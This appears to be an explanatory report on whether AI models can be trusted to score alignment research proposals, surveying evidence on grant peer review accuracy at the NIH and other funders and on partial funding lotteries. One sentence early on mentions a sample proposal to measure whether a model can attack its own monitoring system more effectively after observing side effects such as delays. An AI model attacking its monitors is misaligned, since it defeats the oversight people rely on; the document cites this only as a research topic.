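# Can AI judgment about which alignment research to fund be trusted?

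## What an AI judge of research proposals is asked to do

Alignment research, a large part of AI safety research, aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Governments, AI companies and philanthropists fund it, and they receive more proposals than they can fund. Some funders and laboratories have started asking whether a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, could help them choose. An AI judge is a model used this way to score, compare or rank research proposals. To do this well, it would need what researchers call research taste, the ability to judge, before anyone has done the work, which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

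Some proposals are much easier to judge than others. Suppose a team wants to improve how a strong AI model learns from a weaker model's error-prone answers. This setup stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Researchers measure success by the "performance gap recovered". If the weak model answers 60% of test questions correctly, and the strong model would reach 90% after learning from correct answers, the gap is 30 points. A method that gets the strong model to 80% using only the weak model's answers has recovered two thirds of the gap. The team aims to raise that fraction, and anyone can check at the end of the project whether it rose.

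Now suppose another team wants to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly. No such number exists for work like this, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues explain in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). Nobody can safely put an advanced model in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so the team has to use a substitute, such as a set of test scenarios. Somebody must then judge how much the model's behaviour in those scenarios reveals about its behaviour elsewhere. This kind of research is called hard to verify because no metric can show whether it succeeded.

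Many proposals fall in between. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton), a test of how well AI models judge safety proposals, describes one that would measure whether a model can attack its own monitoring system more effectively after observing side effects such as delays. The project would produce good measurements, but their importance depends on what one expects future models to do.

### From proposal to funded project

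A funder usually sends each proposal to a few reviewers who know the field, puts their assessments before a panel, and pays for the proposals above some cut-off. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), for example, which funds much of American medical research, panel members score a fellowship application from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor), according to Vanderbilt University. The NIH then averages the scores and multiplies by ten. Some applications also receive a percentile, which ranks them against others that the same panel reviewed. An advisory council looks at the results before the funding decision, which the University of Arizona estimates comes nine to ten months after the process began.

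Many NIH institutes used to publish a "payline", a cut-off that almost guaranteed funding to any proposal that met it. According to Virginia Tech's *National Institutes of Health Changes to Funding Paylines*, the agency began moving away from this practice in January 2026, so a strong percentile now helps an application but doesn't determine whether it is funded.

Alignment funding works in much the same way. The Alignment Project, an international fund of about £27 million run by Britain's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications in its first round. The institute assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability. It shortlisted 101, rejecting roughly seven in eight before the in-depth review began. It then helped the shortlisted applicants refine their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board examined the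 full proposals, and 60 received funding.

All of this takes a lot of reading, and the amount is growing. UKRI (UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder) cites very high application volumes as one reason for overhauling its grant assessment from October 2026. AI makes applications easier to write, but it may not be the only cause. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, points out that money is also tighter, which puts researchers under more pressure to win the remaining grants.

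The effect is easier to see in papers than in proposals. arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers, often before a journal has reviewed them, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024. In September 2026 it received 40,363, along with almost 9,000 support tickets. On October 1, Boboris (2026) announced in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that each author may now submit at most two new papers a month and have at most three under consideration at once, a cap she called a stopgap. The archive relies on volunteer moderators, and Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, complained in a statement reported by Gault (2026) that a fairly small group of authors was taking up a disproportionate share of their time. Good papers could wait days or weeks as a result. Submissions still rose in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's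 *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

Proposals are shorter than papers and need no results, so a model can write them even faster. While building their test, Baig and colleagues had a model draft 80 proposals for each of 67 questions, or 5,360 in all. They gave their human reviewers 90 minutes for every 15 proposals. At that pace, one person would need more than 500 hours to review all the drafts.

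### How a language model judges a proposal

The user gives the model the text of a proposal and instructions, which often include a rubric that lists the qualities to weigh and explains what each score means. The model may write out some reasoning before it returns a score.

Two formats are common, and Baig and colleagues used both. In one, the model scores a single proposal from 1 to 5, to two decimal places. In the other, it compares two proposals and gives a probability that one is better. An answer of 0.7 for proposal A favors A but implies that three in ten such answers would be wrong.

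A funder can sort hundreds of proposals directly by single scores, but the model has to apply the same standard for a 4 to each proposal without seeing the others. Comparing proposals in pairs removes that difficulty, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly, reaching 4,950 for 100 proposals. The order of the two proposals can also sway the answer, so careful testers run each pair in both orders and average the results.

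Averaging also helps with single scores, because a model's answer can change with the wording of the instructions. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) found that the individual scores of six freely downloadable models were inaccurate, but that averaged scores, once converted to ranks, bore some relation to human experts' verdicts.

### Four jobs with rising authority

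How good a judge has to be depends on what the funder does with its verdicts.

The most limited job is triage, which removes proposals before full review. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI eliminated half the applications to a cybersecurity call before any person had read them. A triage judge only has to recognise weak proposals, which is probably the easiest part of reviewing. But if nobody reads the rejected proposals, good ones rejected by mistake will go unnoticed.

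A funder could instead use the model as one extra reviewer and average its score with the human reviewers' scores, which limits the effect of a bad score. If three people and one model count equally, a model score that is two points too low reduces the average by half a point, and the people on the panel can still notice that something looks odd. Yusuf thinks the models in his study might be good enough to flag the weakest applications or replace one human reviewer, but not to replace the final panel.

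Final ranking is harder because the obviously weak proposals are already gone. In the Alignment Project's first round, a judge would have had to pick 60 winners from the 101 proposals that survived a severe first cut. A judge that is excellent at separating good proposals from bad ones might still be close to useless at ranking the good ones.

The most powerful job is deciding which topics a programme invites proposals on and how it divides its money between them. Bowkis and colleagues count this kind of steering among the research tasks that people struggle to supervise because human judgment on them is systematically flawed. The judge has to assess whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the whole collection is broad enough. A mistake here leaves very little evidence, because researchers may never write proposals for a line of work the programme has been steered away from,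 whereas a proposal wrongly rejected at triage is still on file with the funder.

### How judges can agree and all be wrong

Before giving a model any of these jobs, a funder would want to know whether its judgments are reliable and valid, two properties that are easy to confuse. Reliability is how far repeated or independent judgments of the same proposal agree. Validity is how far judgments predict what they are supposed to predict.

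Suppose three AI judges each give four proposals a score out of 5. The funder pays for all four, and some years later it is obvious how useful each project was.

| Proposal | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judges' ranking | Actual ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 4 | 1 |

The three judges never differ by more than 0.2 points and rank the proposals in the same order, so their reliability is about as high as it can be. But the project they all ranked last turned out to be the best. Maybe the applicants behind A and B wrote more confidently, and all three judges reward confident writing. A fourth judge with the same habit would make the average more stable but no more accurate.

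The final column is the yardstick, which is what a judge's verdicts are compared with. There are two standard ways to quantify the comparison.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the proposal that the yardstick favours. Four proposals make six pairs, and these judges get only one of them right (A over B), for an accuracy of 17%. Guessing would get 50% on average, so an accuracy of 60% is only a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

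Rank correlation measures how closely two whole rankings agree, on a scale from -1 to 1. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give -1, and unrelated ones come out near 0. The usual version, Spearman's rho, uses the sum of the squared differences between each proposal's two ranks. Here the differences are 2, 2, 1 and 3, so the sum is 4 + 4 + 1 + 9 = 18. For n proposals without ties, rho is 1 − 6 × sum / (n × (n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 108/60, or -0.8.

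Real figures are rarely so extreme. Across 2,267 British grant applications, the best model that Yusuf tested had an average rank correlation of 0.19 with individual human reviewers. The reviewers' average correlation with each other was not much higher, at 0.24. Both measures also depend heavily on which proposals are in the test. Any judge will look better on a mix of very good and very bad proposals than on a shortlist.

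A gap between reliability and validity also appears in real evaluations. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges and three people assessed language models' reasoning about human rights cases. When they scored the answers' comprehensiveness, agreement was 0.41 among the AI judges and 0.09 among the people, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Each AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.16 to 0.33 with the people's average score. These low correlations may partly reflect the people's disagreement with each other, which makes their average an unreliable standard. Even so, the agreement among the AI judges did not indicate how well they matched human opinion.

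A judge can also be consistent simply because it fails to react to changes that matter, and a funder who tests only for consistency can miss this. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited scientific claims and checked whether seven AI judges changed their verdicts on whether the claims went beyond the evidence. The judges kept their verdicts for 94.5% of the edits that should have made no difference, but changed them for only about 32% of the edits that should have changed them.

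### Experts or results as the yardstick

The invented table includes a column of correct answers. No funder has such a column, so people who test AI judges use one of two substitutes.

One is later results, such as how the experiments came out, whether a journal accepted the paper, or how many later papers cited it. These do not depend on anyone's opinion of the original proposal, but they take a long time to arrive. They also exist only for research that somebody carried out, so a funder seldom learns what its rejected proposals would have achieved. Results reflect the team's skill and luck as well as the quality of the idea. Citations measure attention, and work that turns out to be wrong sometimes attracts a lot of it.

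A more basic problem for alignment research is that nobody can safely test in advance whether a powerful system will behave as intended once people rely on it, which is the result that matters most. Later results are therefore a good check on how well a judge assesses projects like the performance-gap one, but a much weaker check for projects like the honesty experiment.

The other substitute is agreement with experts, which TASTE uses. It is available immediately and works equally well for hard-to-verify research, but it doesn't measure whether the experts are right. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that 19th-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. An AI judge in 1880 that agreed perfectly with physicists would have scored full marks while recommending funding for research on something that does not exist.

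Scoring a judge by its agreement with experts would also penalize it for being better than they are, because each time it disagreed with them and was right would count as an error. So a high score shows good judgment only to the extent that the experts can predict what research will achieve.

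## How well expert reviewers predict what research achieves

Most of the evidence on how well expert reviewers predict what research achieves comes from the NIH. The agency has kept review scores for decades, and its grants are easy to follow because researchers name the grant that funded a paper, and later papers and patents cite that paper. Alignment funders have no comparable data, and the Alignment Project made only 60 grants in its first round, while the largest NIH study covers more than 130,000.

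The scores in these studies are percentiles. Lower is better, so an application at the 5th percentile did better than one at the 20th.

### What a better score predicts

Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, followed 137,215 R01 grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. The R01 is the agency's main type of grant for a single research project. For each grant, they counted the papers that acknowledged it within five years, those papers' citations through 2013, and the patents that acknowledged the grant or cited its papers.

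Scores could correlate with citations even if reviewers learned nothing from reading the proposals. Scientists at famous universities may collect more citations whatever they propose, so a panel that ranked applicants only by employer could appear to predict citations fairly well. To address this, Li and Agha added controls step by step. The table shows the drop in output associated with a score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points.

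| What the comparison holds constant | Fewer publications | Fewer citations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.6% | 18.6% |
| Panel, year and NIH institute | 8.8% | 19.6% |
| Also the applicant's publication record | 7.4% | 15.2% |
| Also degrees, experience, past grants, institution, gender and ethnicity | 7.3% | 14.8% |

Most of the citation effect remained when comparing applicants who looked the same on paper. The applicant with the worse score got about 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. The worse-scored grants also led to 14% fewer patents and 19% fewer high-impact publications (papers among the most cited 1% of their year). So the reviewers were learning something from the proposals that they could not have learned from a CV. An AI judge should have to pass the same test, since a model that merely recognised prestigious applicants would also produce a correlation in the first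 row.

The link between review scores and highly cited papers was strongest among the best scores. Grants with percentiles near 0 produced an average of 0.05 more papers in the most cited 0.1% than grants near the 10th percentile did. Such papers are so rare that this difference doubles the average number per grant. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, the difference was only 0.0004. But among funded NIH grants, papers in the least cited fifth were about equally common at every score.

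Reviewers also predicted outcomes less well for new projects than for renewals. *How Effective is Peer Review* (Li, 2015), a set of slides for an NIH meeting, estimates that a score one standard deviation worse went with about 12% fewer citations for new grants and 17% fewer for renewals. A plausible reason is that people reviewing a renewal can look at what the project has already produced. An alignment funder choosing among new teams with new ideas should probably expect something closer to the 12% figure.

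### A second look at the same grants

In April 2015, *The Scientist* covered the Li and Agha paper under the headline "Study: Peer Review Predicts Success" (Williams, 2015). Ten months later, the magazine ran an article about the same set of grants, headlined "NIH Grant Reviews Don't Predict Success" (Grens, 2016).

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) examined whether scores could separate the applications that were still in serious contention for funding. It used data from Li and from Richard Nakamura of the NIH, keeping only the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better. Li and Agha's sample included some grants with scores beyond the 40th percentile, which would have had little chance of funding by 2016.

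They split the grants in half by citations, with the line at 128, and measured how well reviewers' percentile scores distinguished the halves. Their measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random grant from the more-cited half had a better score than a random grant from the less-cited half, counting a tie as half a success. The area was 0.54, compared with 0.5 for guessing, which means reviewers had a pairwise accuracy of 54% for grants on opposite sides of the median.

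Reviewers' percentile scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible score, 17% received no citations.

Fang and colleagues also pointed to two smaller studies that had found no correlation. One covered just over 400 renewal grants at the NIH's institute for general medical sciences, and a sample that small could easily miss a weak correlation. The other, by Danthi and colleagues (2014), covered 1,492 grants at the heart, lung and blood institute and found no relationship between percentile and either publications or citations, even after correcting for many other variables. A sample of that size would usually detect a correlation of 0.1, so scores may have predicted even less in that field than they did across the NIH.

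### Why both headlines were defensible

The two papers disagree much less than the headlines suggest. Both found nearly the same weak relationship between scores and citations, but they drew different conclusions about whether it was good enough. According to Li's slides, a score one percentile point worse went with 5.8 fewer citations. In the full sample, the standard deviation was 10.2 points for scores and 574 for citations, so the correlation was about 5.8 × 10.2 / 574, or 0.10. Fang and colleagues reported that scores explained 0.78% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.09, its square root.

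The average grant in Li and Agha's sample received 291 citations, so a 15% drop is about 43. Gaining 43 citations per grant would be valuable to an agency that funds thousands of projects, provided that citations are worth having. But the standard deviation between grants is 13 times as large, so a project's score is very little help in predicting how that project will turn out.

Both papers also found that most of the scores' predictive power was at the top. In the reanalysis, grants with percentiles of 2 or better received significantly more citations than the rest, while neighbouring scores from 3 onwards were indistinguishable. Fang and colleagues concluded that most applications between the 3rd and 20th percentiles cannot be distinguished by later citations. That goes somewhat further than their comparison of neighbours allows, because a 7 and an 8 would be expected to look alike even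 if a 4 were better than a 19.

They also worried that timing might explain part of the correlation between scores and citations. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, and the NIH became more selective over the years, so recent grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. They couldn't adjust for this, but Li and Agha could, by comparing only grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year. The citation effect then rose slightly, from 18.6% to 19.6%, so timing does not explain it.

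### What the rejected proposals would have shown

All of these studies cover only funded grants, which makes the reviewers look worse at predicting results than they are. Statisticians call this problem range restriction. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, illustrate it with an old test for trainee pilots. Test scores had a correlation of 0.64 with finishing flight school across all candidates, but only 0.18 among the 13% with the best scores.

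The size of the effect can be worked out. Suppose that every proposal gets a score, and that every project would have some eventual impact if a funder paid for it. Put both on scales where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, with higher meaning better, and suppose the true correlation is 0.40. Then:

impact = 0.40 × score + everything the reviewers could not foresee

The total variance of impact is 1. The score contributes 0.40², or 0.16, which leaves 0.84 for the unforeseeable part.

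Now the funder pays for the top 20% of proposals. If scores follow a bell curve, these are the proposals more than 0.84 standard deviations above the average. This number matches the earlier 0.84 only by coincidence. Scores vary less among the funded proposals, with a standard deviation of only 0.468. The unforeseeable part varies as much as before, because the reviewers couldn't select on it.

| | All applicants | Funded top 20% |
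|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of scores | 1 | 0.468 |
| Variance in impact due to the score | 0.16 | 0.16 × 0.468² = 0.035 |
| Variance in impact due to everything else | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Standard deviation of impact | 1 | √0.875 = 0.935 |
| Correlation | 0.40 | 0.40 × 0.468 / 0.935 = 0.20 |

The correlation has halved, although the reviewers are exactly as good as before. They would pick the better project in about 63% of pairs drawn from all applicants, but in only about 56% of pairs drawn from the winners.

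Real cases can differ from what this formula predicts. For the pilots, it predicts a fall from 0.64 to about 0.34, but the actual fall was much steeper.

Estimating how well NIH reviewers predict impact across all applications requires an assumption that nobody can check without carrying out the rejected projects. Fang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 in the top fifth of applications. If scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to about 0.19 among all applicants. If expected impact instead falls by the same amount with every percentile point from 0 to 100, it corresponds to about 0.40. Li and Agha found that the link between scores and impact flattens as scores get worse, which favours the lower figure.

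Selection at the NIH also distorts the evidence in other ways. Lindner and Nakamura examined 39,337 applications for new R01 grants from 2007 and 2008, of which the agency funded 17.4%. Of the funded applications, 97% had percentiles of 30 or better, but about 15% were funded ahead of applications with better scores because institute staff thought they were promising. Funded applications with poor scores are therefore not typical of all applications with poor scores. Li and Agha's data show signs of this selection. Among the 1% of their grants with percentiles worse than 50, those with worse scores tended to have more citations.

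Staff also negotiated changes before funding projects. They cut budgets, shortened projects and could ask applicants to fix weaknesses that reviewers had pointed out. The changes to budgets and durations were largest for the applications with the worst scores. If an applicant fixed a serious flaw that a reviewer had spotted and the project then succeeded, the reviewer's low score might look like a bad prediction.

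The correlation among all applicants is the relevant one for triage, but the lower correlation fairly describes how well reviewers choose among finalists, because those proposals are so close in quality. The distinction matters just as much for AI. A model that picks the better proposal in 65% of pairs from a mixed pool hasn't necessarily outperformed the NIH reviewers, whose 54% came from applications that were nearly all good.

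### Whether citations measure the right thing

Lindner and Nakamura would not accept citations as the measure of a project's success, even if results were available for every rejected project. They argue that scientists often choose references to make their own work more persuasive, and that striking positive results attract more citations than equally relevant studies that found little. Some papers with more than 1,000 citations have turned out to be wrong. A reviewer who gives a low score to a flashy but badly designed study is doing the job properly, but would be judged wrong by citation count if the study were widely cited.

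Both worked at the Center for Scientific Review, the NIH office that runs most of the panels, so they had a reason to discount studies that made the panels look bad. But their argument counts equally against the favourable results from Li and Agha. They thought nobody had yet run a proper test. The NIH would have to fund projects at random from the whole range of scores, let them run without improvements, and judge the results by their validity as well as their influence. A partial lottery, in which chance decides among proposals that pass a first screen, would provide part of that test.

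The objection is a good one, but it applies less to Li and Agha's patent results. These depend less on scientists' citation habits, since private firms hold most of the patents that build on NIH-funded papers, and a firm has money at stake if a finding is false. The effect was about as large for patents as for citations. This falls short of showing that reviewers can identify true and important results, but scores that tracked only fashion would be unlikely to predict patents.

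Evidence from other funders is also mixed. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) reviews much of it, including a study by Gallo and colleagues (2014) of a biological-sciences funder that supported 227 of 2,063 proposals. Scores there correlated moderately with later citations despite their narrow range, though individual results varied widely. The paper also cites Guthrie and colleagues' (2018) systematic review of 105 studies, which concluded that grant review is at best a weak predictor of later performance.

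### How far reviewers agree

Agreement between reviewers can be measured without measuring what the research achieved, so Lindner and Nakamura's objections do not apply to it. The level of agreement also limits how well any single reviewer can predict. If two equally qualified people give the same proposal very different scores, at least one of them is wrong about it, or they are looking for different things.

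Reviewers disagree enough to change who gets funded. Mayo and colleagues (2006) found that in one competition, even the top-ranked proposal could fail to get funding, depending on which two reviewers assessed it. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* reports their estimate that this would have happened in 9% to 35% of cases.

The usual remedy is to add reviewers, and a standard result called the Spearman–Brown formula shows how much this helps. If individual reviewers' scores have a correlation of r with each other, the average of k reviewers will have this correlation with the average of another k:

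k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Suppose the correlation between two individual reviewers' scores, r, is only 0.24. The average scores of two three-person panels would then have a correlation of 0.72 / 1.48, or 0.49. With ten reviewers per panel, the correlation would be 0.76, and reaching 0.9 would take 29 per panel. Few funders could find 29 qualified people for every proposal, which is one reason a cheap AI reviewer looks attractive.

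Averaging the scores of three reviewers like these would also raise the correlation with the project's eventual impact by a factor of about 1.4. This holds only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent, which they aren't if all three share a weakness such as favoring confident writing.

The evidence that discussion resolves reviewers' disagreements is poor, although funders often hope it will. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) had two randomly composed panels score the same 65 proposals. Discussion produced no better agreement between the panels than averaging each panel's pre-meeting scores would have. Pier and colleagues (2017) studied panels modelled on the NIH's and found that discussion increased agreement within each panel but reduced it between panels. Members would probably leave such a meeting more confident in their verdict, even though another panel had reached a different one.

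Ordinary records can't easily show whether specialists in a proposal's exact topic predict its outcome better than other scientists do, because funders don't assign proposals to reviewers at random. Researchers at the Polytechnic University of Milan have registered an experiment, *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, that uses random matching to test whether closer expertise improves predictions. The registry listed it as running from December 2025 to February 2026.

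### Whether reviewers penalise novelty

When reviewers disagree at random, a funder misses some good projects of every kind. A consistent dislike of unfamiliar ideas would be more worrying, especially in alignment research, where nobody yet knows which approach will work. According to *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, the review by Guthrie and colleagues identified a bias against innovative work as the best-documented effect of grant review.

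Li and Agha found that a panel score one standard deviation worse went with 22% fewer papers in the most cited 0.1%, compared with 16% fewer in the most cited 5%. They read this as evidence against the complaint that panels are too timid to back risky projects, because timid panels' scores should predict solid, forgettable papers better than they predict hits.

These findings can both be true. A paper can be very influential without being unusual, for example if it reports a large, clearly important study that researchers in the field were waiting for. More importantly, Li and Agha could only see funded grants, so if reviewers rejected the most unusual proposals, those proposals are missing from the data. Li and Agha acknowledge that they can't directly test whether the NIH rejects high-potential applications, but they think it unlikely because, among funded grants, better scores went with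 more influential research. That reasoning is sound for rejected proposals that resemble the funded ones, but much less so for proposals that reviewers rejected for being too unusual.

A bias of this kind would also pass straight into an AI judge that developers train or grade on expert scores.

### A funder that scores its own forecasts

A funder can test its judgment without waiting decades for citations if its staff write down what they expect from each grant. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has done this for years, and AI safety is one of the areas it funds. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions* (Prieto, 2022) reported how the forecasts had turned out across all of its areas.

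Staff who recommended a grant could add predictions, such as a 70% chance that the recipient would have employees in at least two more European countries by a certain date. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions. Of the 1,345 that were due, they had scored 743 as true or false.

Prieto used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Perfect forecasts score 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217, about an eighth of the way from 0.25 to 0. Untrained participants in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study, had scored 0.21.

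The staff's result was modest because their forecasts had low resolution. Resolution is the ability to give clearly different probabilities to things that will happen and things that won't, and the staff scored 0.037 out of a maximum of 0.25. They were quite well calibrated, but a forecaster whose 60% predictions come true about 60% of the time can still be unable to tell likely successes from likely failures. Prieto's post suggests that better resolution would have required much more time per forecast, as staff produced most of them in seconds or minutes.

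They also seemed overconfident when nearly certain. Events they gave more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time. But this is weak evidence for a general rule, because it rests on just eight scored forecasts.

These figures are weak evidence of how well the staff judge research, and they may overstate the staff's forecasting accuracy. Most forecasters scored their own predictions. Many of the examples concern hiring or other milestones, which are easier to check than the value of a research result. Others depended on opinion, such as a 75% chance that a trusted expert would rate the work "very good" after two years, or an 80% chance that the funder itself would want to renew the grant. Open Philanthropy logged predictions only for grants it approved, so the figures don't show whether it was right to turn down the other proposals.

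Even this much is hard to collect. GiveWell (2024), a charity evaluator that checks its own forecasts, described a January 2022 prediction of what its cost-effectiveness estimate for a water programme would be by April 2023. When April came, it didn't have enough new data to update the estimate, so it couldn't score the prediction.

Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers still often forecast the outcomes of their grants. It closed its separate Forecasting Fund in March 2026 but still supports some forecasting work through other programmes, including the one on AI.

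### What the NIH now does with its scores

According to NIH (2025), only about half of the agency's institutes and centres had set paylines before it stopped using them. Institute directors wrote in February 2026 that the new strategy "codifies the practice many [institutes and centres] already used" (NIH, 2026).

In August the agency proposed going further. Under the plan in NIH's request for comments on reporting review outcomes (2026), panels would still score applications, but applicants, advisory councils and the staff who recommend grants would not see the final scores or percentiles. They would instead see one of three labels: "most competitive" for the top quarter, "competitive" for the next quarter, and "not discussed" for the rest. The notice describes scores as estimates with "imperfect discriminative ability", and the working group behind it had reviewed the literature on how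 well scores predict scientific outcomes. Comments closed on October 13, 2026.

The research only partly supports this proposal. Reviewers can't separate most of the close rivals in the top quarter. But Li and Agha, as well as Fang and colleagues, found that scores were most informative among the very best applications, at least for grants made up to 2008. A label that covers everything from the 1st percentile to the 25th would discard that information. In its response, the Society for Neuroscience (2026) accepted that scores may not distinguish two closely ranked applications, but argued that they can still convey a real difference between the top and bottom of a group.

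NIH now has less time to spend on each application. Its *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 applications under review for January 2027, not counting those from small businesses. Most panels will discuss only 30% to 35% of their applications, down from about half, and those in the middle third can receive funding without discussion.

NIH funding is also scarcer. *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, a blog post by the pseudonymous NIH reviewer DrugMonkey (2026), puts the overall success rate at about 13% in the 2025 financial year, down from about 20%. Only applications at the 4th percentile or better were nearly certain of funding, compared with roughly the 9th in earlier years. If success rates stay near 13%, NIH will turn down about half of the applications labelled "most competitive", and the staff choosing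 between them will not know their scores.

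## What funders do when reviewers cannot separate good proposals

A funder whose reviewers can't tell which good proposals are best can hold a partial lottery, choosing at random among some or all of the proposals that pass a first screen. The Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major government funder to do this, in 2013, and funders in Germany, Switzerland, Austria and Britain have followed. Scientists are still debating the idea. The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026), an opinion piece for neuroscientists, argues that luck has always helped decide which proposals above a certain quality get funded.

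### Where chance comes in

Suppose a funder has 100 proposals and enough money for 20. The simplest scheme is a threshold draw, in which reviewers decide only whether each proposal is good enough, and a lottery picks the winners from those that pass. If 40 pass, each has a 50% chance of being funded.

The funder could instead pay for the clearly strongest proposals first, perhaps the top 10, and draw the other 10 by lottery from the next 30. Britain's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) has used this kind of scheme since 2023.

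The most cautious option is a tie-break lottery. The funder ranks all the proposals as usual, funds perhaps the top 15, and picks the last five at random from the ten proposals closest to the cut-off.

### How four funders run their draws

New Zealand's Explorer Grants use a threshold draw to fund health research ideas that could transform a field. Each grant pays NZ$150,000 over up to two years. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) describes the rules. Applicants submit anonymous six-page proposals. Three panel members each vote yes or no on whether the idea is potentially transformative and viable, and proposals with at least two yes votes enter the pool. Staff then give each one a random number in Excel and fund them in that order until the money runs out.

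Chance plays a smaller part in this scheme than people tend to think. From 2013 to 2019 the council received 394 applications. The panels rejected 308, 30 lost in the draw, and 56 won grants. In 2016 and 2018 the council had enough money to fund every proposal that passed the panels.

The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, ran a programme called Experiment! from 2013 to 2021, with grants of up to €120,000 for risky ideas in science and engineering. The foundation added a lottery in 2017. According to Knoke, in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, staff shortlisted 80 to 120 proposals per round, and a jury picked the best 15 to 20. The foundation then entered every proposal the jury considered fundable into the lottery, including the jury's own picks, and drew the same number at random. This gave it two groups of projects from the same applicant pool, one chosen by experts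 and one by chance.

The Swiss National Science Foundation has drawn lots to break ties between proposals since 2019. In *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021) set out a Bayesian model that treats each score as a mixture of the proposal's true quality, the reviewer's general strictness and random error. The model produces an expected rank for each proposal and an interval of plausible ranks around it. The expected rank of the last proposal the budget can cover becomes a provisional funding line. The foundation funds proposals whose whole interval is above the line, rejects those whose whole interval is below it, and draws lots among the rest.

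Very few proposals end up in the Swiss draw. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) applied the rule to the foundation's data on 353 proposals from 2020. The rule accepted 28.0% of them outright (about 99) and sent 3.7% (about 13) to the draw, where seven would have won.

Since 2022, the British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its £10,000 Small Research Grants by random draw among applications that pass a threshold. Its Fellows assess each application, and about 60% pass. Under the *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2026-2027*, unsuccessful applicants learn whether they failed the threshold or lost the draw. Those who lost the draw can resubmit the same proposal once, after sitting out a round. The academy doesn't guarantee that it will pass the threshold again, presumably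 because a second set of assessors might disagree with the first.

### Who applies and who wins

Several funders hoped that a draw would reduce bias, and the British Academy has reported some of the largest changes. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 per round to more than 1,100. The share of applications from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%.

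Their share of awards was two percentage points below their share of applications before and after the change. So most of the increase in awards came from a change in who applied, not from fairer treatment of applicants. A fair draw can favour one group only by luck, so any lasting gap must come from the threshold stage.

The lottery seems to have attracted the extra applicants. In *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) used the academy's fellowship schemes, which had no lottery, as a comparison and estimated that the switch brought in about 500 more applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. These applicants may have expected fairer treatment or better odds.

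NERC's *Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025) compared four funding rounds under its new partial randomisation scheme with four under its old schemes. The gaps in success rates by sex, ethnicity and disability all shrank, but none of the changes was statistically significant, and some of the improvement was luck. A typical draw would have left white applicants' success rate about 12 percentage points above that of other applicants, but the actual draw left it about 9 points above. Even a draw among all fundable proposals would have done little to close the gaps, because reviewers had already sorted the proposals into bands.

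Women won one in six Volkswagen Foundation grants before the foundation introduced the draw and one in four afterwards, which matched their share of applicants. Knoke attributes the rise to the draw helping early-career researchers, more of whom are women.

### Time and acceptance

A lottery should save panels some arguments. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) quotes the UK Metascience Unit, a government team that studies research funding, on how panellists can "agree to disagree" about proposals near the cut-off. NERC and the Volkswagen Foundation also expect or report a somewhat lighter burden on reviewers. But a lottery that attracts far more applicants, as the British Academy's did, gives reviewers more proposals to screen.

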